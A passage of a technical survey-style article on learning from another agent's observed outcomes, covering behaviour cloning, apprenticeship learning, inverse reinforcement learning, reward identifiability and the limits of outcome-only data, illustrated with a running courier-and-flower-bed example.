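# Learning from the Observed Outcomes of Another Agent's Behaviour

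## What the learner sees and what is hidden

Learning from observed outcomes is the problem of learning how to act, or what another agent was trying to achieve, from the results of that agent's behaviour. It is related to two older subjects: imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert from recorded demonstrations, and inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner uses such demonstrations to infer the expert's goals. Both usually need a record of what the expert did at every moment, which can be hard to get. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of a person teaching a robot by moving its arm, where the robot has to log the torques in its joints as well as their angles. People imitate each other without such a log. Often only the result is available, such as a tidied room or the answer to a sum.

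Suppose a courier delivers parcels to a house behind a flower bed. The courier arrives on time with probability 0.9 when cutting across the bed and 0.6 when taking the path around it. An observer in the house sees only whether the parcel was on time, not which way the courier came, how often the courier cuts across, or whether the courier cares about the flowers.

### States, actions and policies

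The agent whose behaviour produced the outcomes is the *demonstrator*, whether or not it meant to demonstrate anything. The usual mathematical description of its situation is a Markov decision process. At step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. These probabilities are the *dynamics*. They depend on the present state and action and not on anything earlier, which is what "Markov" refers to. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. One attempt produces a *trajectory*, the sequence $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots, s_T)$ of states and actions. If $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states, a policy produces the trajectory $\tau$ with probability

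$$p_\pi(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\, \prod_{t<T} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\; \prod_{t<T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, set it out. The product mixes the agent's choices (the $\pi$ terms) with the luck of the environment (the $P$ terms), and an observer who sees only the result gets the two together.

A *reward function* $R(s,a)$ scores how well states and actions serve the agent's aim. The *return* of an attempt is its total reward, $G(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$, where the discount factor $\gamma \le 1$ can make later rewards count for less. The *value* of a policy is its expected return.

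The courier's problem has only one decision state, at the edge of the flower bed, and two actions. The dynamics are the numbers 0.9 and 0.6. The policy is a single number, the probability of cutting across. The reward function could be punctuality alone, or punctuality minus a penalty for flattened flowers.

One more quantity comes up constantly. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often the policy visits each state, or takes each action in each state. For behaviour that runs on indefinitely, with $\gamma$ below 1, *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines it as

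$$d_\pi(s,a) = \frac{\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, q_t(s,a)}{\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t},$$

where $q_t(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. The denominator equals $1/(1-\gamma)$ and makes the frequencies add up to 1.

For attempts that end, *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) uses the expected number of visits to each state per attempt. The discounted version is useful for two reasons. First, the expected return is the average of $R$ under $d_\pi$, up to the constant $1/(1-\gamma)$, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward function. Second, dividing $d_\pi(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives the policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, at least in states the policy visits. This division requires an occupancy measure over both states and actions.

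### Four kinds of outcome

An *outcome* is what is visible once an attempt is over. Formally it is a function of the trajectory, $\omega = f(\tau)$. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, allow any function at all, and they write $f(\omega \mid \tau)$, a probability distribution, because one trajectory can have several outcomes (every state that the agent later passes through can count as one). An *outcome label* is a record, attached to the whole attempt, that states its outcome. Four kinds matter here:

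- A final state: how things stand when the attempt is over. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, work from a single one, on the grounds that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves.
- An answer: the text or value that the demonstrator gave in reply to a question. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, but Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, treat the whole answer as one action, since any score typically comes only at the end. An answer in this sense is both what the demonstrator did and how it turned out.
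- A success bit: 1 for success, 0 for failure. Russo divides the states in which an attempt can end into successful and failed ones, which makes the bit a function of the final state. The observer in the house gets a success bit.
- A return: the attempt's total score. This is normally a sum over steps, though *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also covers scores that are not sums, such as an "all-success" outcome.

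The kinds are not sharply distinct. Anyone can turn a return into a success bit by picking a threshold, although Russo warns that the threshold may be a poor proxy for the true objective. A success bit from a person may not be a fixed function of the trajectory. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) cites experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to what they expected of it, so the same performance might get a 1 at first and a 0 once the person has come to expect more.

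### From the full policy down to a single bit

What a learner might observe runs from the demonstrator's complete policy to one bit per attempt.

| What the learner observes | What this step removes | In the courier's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The full policy | Nothing | The probability of cutting across |
| State-action trajectories | Choices in states that the demonstrator never reached | A diary of each day's route and arrival |
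| State sequences | The actions | A camera that logs the courier's position |
| Final states | Everything on the way | The doorstep, the clock and the flower bed afterwards |
| Success bits | Everything about the ending except whether it was a success | "On time" or "late" |

Some steps put the learner at a greater disadvantage than others. With enough state-action trajectories, a learner can estimate the policy to any desired accuracy in every state the demonstrator visits, so seeing trajectories instead of the full policy is only a small disadvantage unless the learner reaches a state the demonstrator never visited.

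How much the learner loses when the actions are hidden depends on the dynamics. Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017), in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, note that in a deterministic environment two successive observations of an agent are enough to work out what it did. This also requires different actions to have different effects. The courier's route, for example, is clear from the camera. When the environment is random, or two actions look the same from outside, the learner can't be sure of the actions from the states alone. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) obtains a unique policy from successive states only when a reward on pairs of states is equivalent to a reward on states and actions.

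A learner that sees only the final state cannot directly observe detours, near misses or the order of events, although some traces may remain, such as a courier's footprints in a flower bed. Even these are lost if the learner is told only whether the courier succeeded. It is harder to say what a series of such success-or-failure signals still reveals about the courier's route.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the formal reason for ranking observations in this way. They treat a source of data as a function $f$ that takes the true reward function and returns what the learner sees, in the limit of unlimited data. If $f$ returns the same result for two reward functions, the learner cannot tell them apart with any amount of this data. If a second source $g$ can be computed from the first,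 so that $g(R) = h(f(R))$ for some fixed rule $h$, then $g$ also fails to separate any two reward functions that $f$ fails to separate. Each step down the table applies such a rule: running the policy through the dynamics, deleting the actions, keeping only the last state, or looking up whether that state counts as a success. Ambiguity can therefore grow or stay the same on the way down, but not shrink. A quantity is *identifiable* when the distribution of the observed data, together with the stated assumptions, fixes it uniquely. By the same argument, a quantity that is not identifiable from data higher in the table is not identifiable from data lower down.

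This argument holds only if the rule $h$ is fixed. If success means whatever the demonstrator wanted, $h$ depends on the unknown reward function, and a success bit carries information that a complete recording of the attempt lacks, namely whether the demonstrator wanted this ending. Returns do not fit into the table for a similar reason. Two attempts can end in the same state with different returns, and a learner that does not know the reward function cannot compute the return even from a full trajectory.

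### What can stand in for the missing data

A learner that gets thin data usually has something else to go on.

The learner may be able to practise. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) distinguishes offline imitation, in which the learner has a fixed set of expert trajectories and no further contact with the environment or the expert, from interactive imitation. The learner may also have its own reward. Borsa and colleagues put a learner in a maze with a teacher that knew which of several corners held the goal. They rewarded the learner for reaching the goal but not for following the teacher. When the learner could not see the goal, it could still do better by using the teacher's movements. The learner's reward can also differ from the demonstrator's. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011), an observer watches how a mentor moves from state to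 state and uses this to improve its own model of the environment, which it can then use to pursue its own goals.

The learner may know the dynamics, in which case it can work out where any policy would lead without trying it, as an observer who knows the figures 0.9 and 0.6 can. *GRAIL* (2026) describes inverse reinforcement learning as recovering a reward function under known dynamics. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives separate lower bounds for a learner that knows the transition probabilities and one that cannot interact at all.

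The learner may have a *reward class*, a set of reward functions that it considers possible. Joshi and colleagues measure the size of such a class by its logarithm. If the class contains every scoring network with $N$ parameters of 32 bits each, the logarithm is at most $32N$, so even a very large class can be manageable. It is more common to assume instead that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a limited set, a *policy class*. In Joshi and colleagues' example of mathematics problems, a reward class has to model what makes a solution correct, whereas a policy class has to model how particular students write their solutions.

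Finally, the learner may assume that the demonstrator is competent. Gammelli and colleagues describe imitation learning as relying on the assumption that the expert's behaviour is optimal, or at least good, which lets the learner do without a reward function. This assumption matters most when the learner is trying to infer the demonstrator's goals, because an incompetent agent's results are poor evidence of what it was trying to achieve. It matters less when the learner only has to match the demonstrator's performance. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, drop the assumption. Their learner has a finite reward class and gets no reward feedback, and it competes with the demonstrator however good or bad the demonstrator is.

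### Three aims

"Learning from the demonstrator" can mean three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

A learner may want to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, taking each action about as often as the demonstrator does in the same state. *Behaviour cloning* tries to do this by using supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. In the courier example, this means finding the probability that the courier takes the short cut.

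A learner may instead want to do as well as the demonstrator. If $\hat\pi$ is the learner's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the demonstrator's, the requirement is

$$V(\hat\pi) \ge V(\tilde\pi) - \varepsilon$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. Joshi and colleagues argue that this is usually the real objective when a system answers questions. A gold medal at a mathematics olympiad takes one correct solution to each problem, in anybody's style. For the courier, if punctuality is all that counts, it means delivering on time at least as often.

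Or a learner may want to infer what the demonstrator wanted, that is, the reward function. Does the courier care about the flowers?

A learner that perfectly reproduces the expert's behaviour will perform equally well as long as it faces the same dynamics. Equal performance doesn't require perfect reproduction, though, because quite different policies can earn the same return. It also doesn't require knowing the true reward function. Gammelli and colleagues give a short proof for the case in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a weight vector of length at most 1. If the learner's expected feature totals are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, then its expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's for any such weights.

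Inferring the reward function is the hardest of the three, because many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. It is useful when the learner's body or surroundings differ from the demonstrator's, so that copying would be a mistake. Skalse and colleagues add that the remaining ambiguity does no harm when every reward function that fits leads to the same result in the intended use. A learner that only needs an optimal policy for one environment can stop once one policy is optimal under all the remaining reward functions.

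### Labels with and without the actions

"Learning from outcomes" covers two kinds of record. In the first, the learner sees the full trajectory of each attempt, including the actions, along with a label for the outcome. Both Russo and Emmons et al. use records of this kind, and the learner can copy successful attempts only because the actions are recorded. In the second, the learner sees only the outcome label.

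When the learner sees the actions, labels on whole trajectories can work surprisingly well. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) shows how to convert trajectories labelled only with their total reward into trajectories with a reward for each step. The loss from doing this depends on how well the data cover the relevant states and actions, and is otherwise at most polynomial in the length of a trajectory. This result requires the label to be the sum of the rewards for each step. For labels that combine the steps in other ways, *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* proves that a learner can need a number of trajectories that grows like $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps, to get within 1/8 of the best achievable value.

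Hidden actions cause a more basic problem, because the observer doesn't know which option produced the outcome. *Learning what they think vs. learning what they do* (2020) models learning from other people's experience, with an observer who sees both what someone chose and what came of it. The observer keeps an estimate $m_j$ of how good each option $j$ is. When someone chooses $j$ and receives a payoff $y$, the observer moves the estimate part of the way towards that payoff, from $m_j$ to $m_j + \phi(y - m_j)$. The observer would learn from their own experience in the same way, though the learning rate $\phi$ may differ. An observer who hears only that the parcel was late can't apply this rule, because they don't know whether to update the estimate for the short cut or the one for the path.

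Answers can include the demonstrator's actions or leave them out. A learner that has everything the demonstrator wrote has the actions. But if it has only the last line of a calculation, without the *chain of thought* (the intermediate reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer), most of the actions are hidden, as they are for the observer in the house.

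## What imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning assume

Most methods of imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning start from a record that includes the demonstrator's actions, which an observer of outcomes doesn't have. They use these actions at some steps of the calculation and rely on assumptions about the demonstrator at others, so it helps to go through the calculations before considering how to learn without the actions.

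### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning takes $N$ recorded attempts and looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. If $\Pi$ is the set of policies that the learner considers and $H$ is the number of steps in an attempt (the *horizon*), the learner chooses

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{H} \log \pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i).$$

This is the logarithm of the probability of the whole dataset, without the terms for the dynamics. Those terms don't depend on $\pi$, so behaviour cloning can drop them and needs no knowledge of the dynamics or contact with the environment. When there are few states and $\Pi$ contains every policy, the learned policy is a table of the observed action frequencies. If a courier cut across the flower bed on 73 of 100 mornings, the learned policy does so with probability 0.73.

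Imitation runs into trouble when a mistake takes the learner to a state that the record doesn't cover. Rajaraman and colleagues give an informal version of the argument. Suppose that, in an attempt of $H$ steps, the demonstrator earns 1 at every step, while the learner picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and earns nothing from its first mistake onwards. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and the learner then loses $H-t+1$. Summing over $t$ gives an expected loss of at most $\min\{H, \varepsilon H^2\}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the learner loses about 4.9 in an attempt of 100 steps and about 18.8 in one of 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the loss.

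A better algorithm can't avoid this in general. For a problem with $|S|$ states and a demonstrator that never randomises, Rajaraman and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning loses at most on the order of

$$\frac{|S|H^2}{N},$$

and that every algorithm loses this much on some problem, up to a constant factor. The ratio $|S|/N$ reflects how often the learner meets a state that is missing from the record. In such a state it knows neither what the demonstrator would do nor where its own actions would lead. The lower bound holds even if the learner can ask the demonstrator for advice during $N$ attempts of its own. Knowing the dynamics does help. Their second algorithm copies the demonstrator in recorded states, and elsewhere picks actions that bring its pattern of visits close to the demonstrator's. This reduces the loss to the order of $|S|H^{3/2}/N$ or less.

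*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the $H^2$ factor depends on what the learner assumes about the policy. The paper assumes that $\Pi$ contains the demonstrator's policy, a condition known as *realizability*. If the total reward of an attempt lies between 0 and $B$, and the demonstrator doesn't randomise, then behaviour cloning with the objective above loses at most on the order of $B \log|\Pi| / N$, which does not depend explicitly on $H$. If each step can earn up to 1, then $B = H$ and this bound grows in proportion to $H$ instead of $H^2$.

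This is consistent with the older bound, which allows the demonstrator to follow a different rule at every step. There are then $|A|^{|S|H}$ deterministic policies, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, so $\log|\Pi| = |S|H\log|A|$ and the bound again grows with $H^2$. The improvement comes from assuming that one rule covers all the steps, so that the class of policies doesn't grow with the horizon. Foster and colleagues also prove that even with a single rule, the growth can be quadratic if the demonstrator randomises. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss as a share of the achievable reward did not increase as the attempts got longer.

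Realizability is a strong condition when the demonstrator is a person with habits of their own. Joshi and colleagues' reward class, mentioned earlier, is one way to avoid assuming it.

### Apprenticeship learning

Apprenticeship learning, in its narrower sense, tries to match the demonstrator's value without knowing the reward function. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain the usual approach in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner assumes that the reward is a weighted sum $\theta^\top \phi(s,a)$ of known features $\phi$, with unknown weights $\theta$, and looks for a policy whose expected discounted feature totals equal the demonstrator's. That policy earns the same return as the demonstrator's for any $\theta$, by the argument about feature totals in the previous section.

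In the courier's case, the features could be punctuality and flattened flowers. A courier who cuts across on 73% of mornings arrives on time on about 82% of mornings. A learner that reproduces both figures does as well as the courier, whether or not the courier cares about the flowers.

The learner here needs the demonstrator's average for every feature that might matter, and a way to find a policy that produces those averages, either from known dynamics or by practice. It doesn't need to copy individual actions. The feature list must be complete. If the courier is also trying not to wake a baby and noise isn't on the list, a learner can match every listed average and still do worse by the courier's standards.

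### Inverse reinforcement learning and the noisily rational agent

Matching feature totals leaves $\theta$ open, and inverse reinforcement learning tries to find it. The early versions assumed a perfectly rational demonstrator. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem of Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell for rewards that depend only on the state. Let the vector $R$ list these rewards, let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and let $P_\pi$ be the matrix under the policy $\pi$. Then $\pi$ is optimal exactly when

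$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the value of each state under $\pi$, so the condition is that taking $a$ once and then returning to $\pi$ never increases this value. Every observed policy therefore yields a set of linear inequalities, and any reward function that satisfies them explains the behaviour.

Perfect rationality fits people badly. A courier who crosses the bed on 73 mornings and walks round it on 27 is optimal only if the two routes are worth exactly the same. *Maximum causal entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, due to Brian Ziebart, handles this by modelling a demonstrator that gets a bonus for randomising. It maximises

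$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the choice at step $t$, that is, the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid s_t)$ over the actions, with each action weighted by its probability. For attempts that run on indefinitely, the policy that solves this problem is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\lambda}\right),$$

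with

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ and then continuing to act in the same noisy way, and $V(s)$ is a smoothed maximum of $Q$ over the actions. The agent is more likely to choose better actions, and larger mistakes are rarer than smaller ones. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the agent almost always picks the best action, and as $\lambda$ grows, its choices approach uniformly random. If the courier values punctuality at 1 and everything else at 0, the short cut has value 0.9 and the path 0.6. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the courier takes the short cut with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$.

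"Causal" means that the entropy at each step depends only on what the agent knows at that step. An older version of the method uses the entropy of whole trajectories instead. Gleave and Toyer show that in a random environment, this version can predict that the agent will take a dangerous short cut, because it treats chance outcomes as if the agent could choose them.

Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. In their *dynamic discrete choice* models, the agent always picks its best option, but its tastes fluctuate in ways only it can observe. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and show that, for a standard distribution of these fluctuations, the two kinds of model give the same choice probabilities. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, concludes that no record of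 states and actions can distinguish this model from one in which the agent makes errors.

To fit the model, the learner guesses $\theta$, solves the equations for $Q$ and $V$, and computes the feature totals the resulting policy would produce. It then moves $\theta$ in the direction of the demonstrator's totals minus the policy's, and repeats. When the reward is linear in the features, this is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the demonstrator's actions, given enough data.

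The likelihood connects the method closely to behaviour cloning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that cloning over a class of policies is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning over the rewards $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$ for the policies in that class. Cloning restricts the policies the demonstrator could be following, whereas inverse reinforcement learning restricts the rewards it could be pursuing. They also show that, for linear rewards, the squared error in $\theta$ falls in proportion to $1/N$ when the error in each direction is weighted by its effect on the fit.

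The full list of inputs is longer than the word "demonstrations" suggests:

- The demonstrator's policy, or enough trajectories of states and actions to estimate it.
- The dynamics, together with the assumption that the demonstrator's beliefs about them are correct. Economists call this *rational expectations*. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that turned the problem round: its researchers assumed that servers want to win the game, and inferred what the servers believed about their own serves.
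- The discount factor $\gamma$, which researchers often simply assume.
- A model of rationality that links rewards to behaviour, here the exponential formula and the value of $\lambda$.

When these assumptions hold, the method can work at great scale. Rawat and Rust describe a model of route preferences that researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Fitting it required data on which roads people took, and arrival times alone would not have been enough.

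### Why even the full policy leaves the reward open

Suppose the learner has the demonstrator's entire policy and knows the dynamics exactly. It still can't pin down the reward function.

The simplest counterexample is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under this reward, so it explains any behaviour if the demonstrator is assumed to be perfectly rational. Amin and Singh point out that this remains true however many environments the learner observes. The maximum causal entropy model assumes instead that the demonstrator is more likely to choose actions with higher value. This excludes the zero reward in most cases, because an agent with zero reward would choose uniformly at random.

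*Potential shaping* causes an ambiguity that survives this assumption. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state and define

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent now receives an extra reward on entering a state and loses it on leaving. Substituting $R'$ into the equations above gives $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ and $V'(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s)$. This leaves the difference $Q - V$ and the policy unchanged.

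Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that this is the whole of the ambiguity in the maximum causal entropy model when the learner knows $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and the dynamics. For any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward function gives the observed policy and has $v$ as its value function:

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

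Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 4 actions, the learner has 40 rewards to find. The policy provides only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The remaining 10 unknowns are the values of $v$. If the learner also has to infer the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics, the transition probabilities add 400 more unknowns. Cao and colleagues worked with finitely many states and actions, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have since extended the result to infinite spaces.

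Setting $v$ to zero gives the reward $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which fits any such policy perfectly but doesn't explain it, because it rewards the agent for whatever it does. As Rawat and Rust stress, the difference shows up when the dynamics change. Suppose someone repairs the path, so that a courier who takes it is on time with probability 0.95. With $\lambda = 0.3$, a courier who values punctuality will now cross the bed on only 46% of mornings. The reward $\lambda \log \pi$ still predicts 73%, because it rewards the crossing itself.

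One remedy is to fix some rewards in advance. A learner that knows the reward of one "anchor" action in each state can recover all the others. Kang gives the example of a bus maintenance model, where the anchor is replacing the engine at a known cost. The log-probabilities give the differences in $Q$ between actions, the anchor's known reward gives the level of $Q$, and the equation for $Q$ then gives the remaining rewards.

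Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalisation and not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it far from innocuous. Both are right, but about different uses of the learned rewards. An anchor never prevents the model from fitting the observed policy, so a learner used only to reproduce behaviour can choose one arbitrarily. But a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even when the fit is perfect, and the error appears only when the learner uses those rewards to predict behaviour under new dynamics. The same caution applies to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), which uses a normalisation to pick one reward from a set of equivalent ones. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses prior assumptions that the reward is sparse or has low rank.

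Machine-learning researchers have also tried to train models to separate reward from shaping. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's transitions from the learner's. One part of its score is meant to be the reward, and another is meant to absorb the shaping. Kang shows that even after ideal training, the score recovers only $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which behaviour cloning also provides. Isolating the true reward requires four further conditions: the reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact optimum.

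Rawat and Rust cite work from 2021 and 2026 showing that some predictions about a changed environment are the same under every reward that fits the observed behaviour, so making them doesn't require knowing which reward is correct.

### Watching the demonstrator in more than one environment

Another possible remedy is to observe the agent after its environment changes. For example, a courier who values punctuality and one who likes crossing flower beds behave alike while the path is broken, but differently once someone repairs it.

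Cao and colleagues state when this works. Suppose two agents share a reward function but have different discount factors $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$, or face different dynamics $P$ and $\tilde P$. The pair is *value-distinguishing* if the equation

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde w(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

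holds only when at least one of $w$ and $\tilde w$ is constant. In that case no shaping of the reward other than adding a constant can escape notice in both environments, and the two policies together fix the reward up to that constant. The equation imposes $|S||A|$ conditions on $2|S|$ unknowns, so the pair will usually qualify if the actions have varied enough effects. With estimated policies there is a practical catch. If the environments are nearly alike, the equations are badly conditioned and small errors in the policies become large errors in the reward.

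A deadline can also help a learner identify rewards when it observes only one agent. If the reward doesn't change over time and the learner knows what the final state is worth to the agent, the learner can determine the remaining rewards up to a constant from how the policy changes as the deadline approaches. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition, which is roughly that the available actions lead to sufficiently different patterns of state visits.

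Amin and Singh go further and let the learner design the environments. If the learner can choose any dynamics for a fixed set of states and actions, a few experiments determine a state-based reward up to its zero point and scale, unless the true reward is constant. The scale remains unknown because their agent is perfectly rational, so multiplying all its rewards by 2 doesn't change its behaviour. In Cao and colleagues' model, the known $\lambda$ fixes the scale.

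### Separating what an agent wants from how well it pursues it

These results all take the model of rationality as given. The courier example shows how much the inferred preferences depend on that model. Suppose punctuality is worth 1 and each crossing carries a penalty $c$ for the flowers. A crossing rate of 73% then requires $(0.3 - c)/\lambda = 1$. If $\lambda = 0.3$, the penalty is 0 and the courier doesn't care about the flowers. If $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.2. If $\lambda = 0.6$, the penalty is $-0.3$, which means the courier likes trampling the flowers.

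If the path were repaired, these three couriers would cross on 46%, 8% and 60% of mornings, so an observer could tell them apart. This works only because all three obey the exponential formula. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop any such formula and describe an agent as a pair $(p, R)$, where the *planner* $p$ is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and wants to recover $R$. This is impossible without further assumptions, since for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to choose the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward.

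One might hope to discard such contrived planners by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes matters worse. Three explanations are hardly more complex than the policy itself:

- The agent wants nothing and follows $\pi$ regardless.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for each action that $\pi$ prescribes, and greedily takes it.
- The agent gets a reward of $-1$ for each action that $\pi$ prescribes, and greedily takes the worst action available.

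A realistic account of human biases and aims is much longer than any of these. If the true pair is $(p, R)$, the reward $-R$ gives the same behaviour when combined with a planner that reverses the sign of its reward before applying $p$. This second pair has nearly the same complexity as the first. Observing more environments may not help, because both pairs give the same behaviour in those environments too.

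The argument about simplicity is partly informal, because complexity depends on the programming language used to write the explanations, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" one. The impossibility result without a preference for simplicity doesn't depend on the language. Inverse reinforcement learning can still give good answers where demonstrators are close to noisily rational, because the formula is then a good approximation. But a good fit is no evidence for the model of rationality, so support for the model has to come from elsewhere.

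*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes one such source, tasks where the researcher already knows the reward. In a driving task, for example, hitting obstacles is plainly undesirable, so the number of collisions indicates the driver's skill. The learner can then apply that estimate to tasks with unknown rewards, provided people plan the same way in both.

### Which steps fail when only outcomes remain

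For behaviour cloning the failure is immediate. The objective contains $\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, and the learner has no $a_t$ to put into it. It could try to maximise the probability of the observed outcomes instead. But the probability of an outcome $\omega$ is a sum over all the trajectories that end in it,

$$\Pr(\omega) = \sum_{\tau : f(\tau) = \omega} p_\pi(\tau),$$

and the dynamics no longer drop out of its logarithm. The learner has to know them just to score a candidate policy. Realizability also loses much of its force. With recorded actions, more data eventually rules out every wrong policy in $\Pi$ that differs from the demonstrator's in the states it visits. With outcomes alone, two such policies may produce the same results equally often, and then no amount of data will separate them.

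Apprenticeship learning still works if the learner can read every relevant feature from the outcome. In the courier example, a photograph showing the doorstep, the clock and the flower bed would be enough. A success bit gives the average of only one feature, punctuality, and matching that average doesn't guarantee that the learner treats the flowers as the courier does.

When the learner sees only outcomes, inverse reinforcement learning fails halfway through its loop. The learner can still guess a reward and solve for $Q$ and $V$, since this requires only the guess, the dynamics and the model of rationality. But it can't compare the resulting feature totals with the demonstrator's. It can instead predict outcomes from each guess and compare them with the outcomes it sees, as Shah and colleagues do with a single final state. The learner then has to get the dynamics from another source, whereas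 a learner with long trajectories can estimate them by counting how often each action led to each state.

The remedies for shaping also work less well when the learner sees only outcomes. Anchor actions require the log-probabilities of the demonstrator's choices, which the learner no longer has. Changing the environment still changes the outcomes, but mostly for a reason unrelated to the demonstrator's aims. After the repair, the courier who values punctuality arrives on time on 92.7% of mornings, and the courier who likes crossing flower beds on 91.3%. An observer who sees the routes compares 46% with 73% and can tell the couriers apart, by two standard errors, in about a dozen mornings. An observer who sees only whether the parcel was late needs roughly 1,600 mornings.

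An outcome label can help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, which remains even when the full policy is known. If the label records whether the demonstrator wanted the outcome, $R$ and $-R$ no longer fit equally well, because they differ on which attempts were successes. Such a label is an assumption about the demonstrator's aims, of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann show to be unavoidable, and it is only as reliable as the labeller's knowledge of those aims.

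## What outcomes reveal when the choices behind them are hidden

An observer who sees only whether each parcel arrived on time can estimate how often the courier cuts across the flower bed, provided the observer knows how reliable each route is. Without that knowledge, the observer can't work it out, no matter how many deliveries they see.

### Different behaviour with the same results

Different trajectories can usually produce the same outcome. Costa and Botelho (2014), in *Learning by Observation of Agent Software Images*, give the example of a program that could multiply two numbers or get the same product by repeated addition. Multiplying is clearly better, but a learner that sees only the product can't tell which method the program used. Costa and Botelho therefore gave their software agents a log that other agents could consult, listing each action and the conditions in which the agent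 took it.

As with reward functions, no amount of data can distinguish two policies that lead to the same distribution of outcomes. This is because anything the learner computes from the labels, from a simple average to a neural network's output, has the same distribution under both policies.

The *data-processing inequality* is a more general result, which also covers labels that carry a little information. Let $A$ be the route, $Y$ the label, and $H(Y)$ the entropy of the label, with logarithms to base 2 so that the unit is the bit. The information that the label carries about the route is

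$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A),$$

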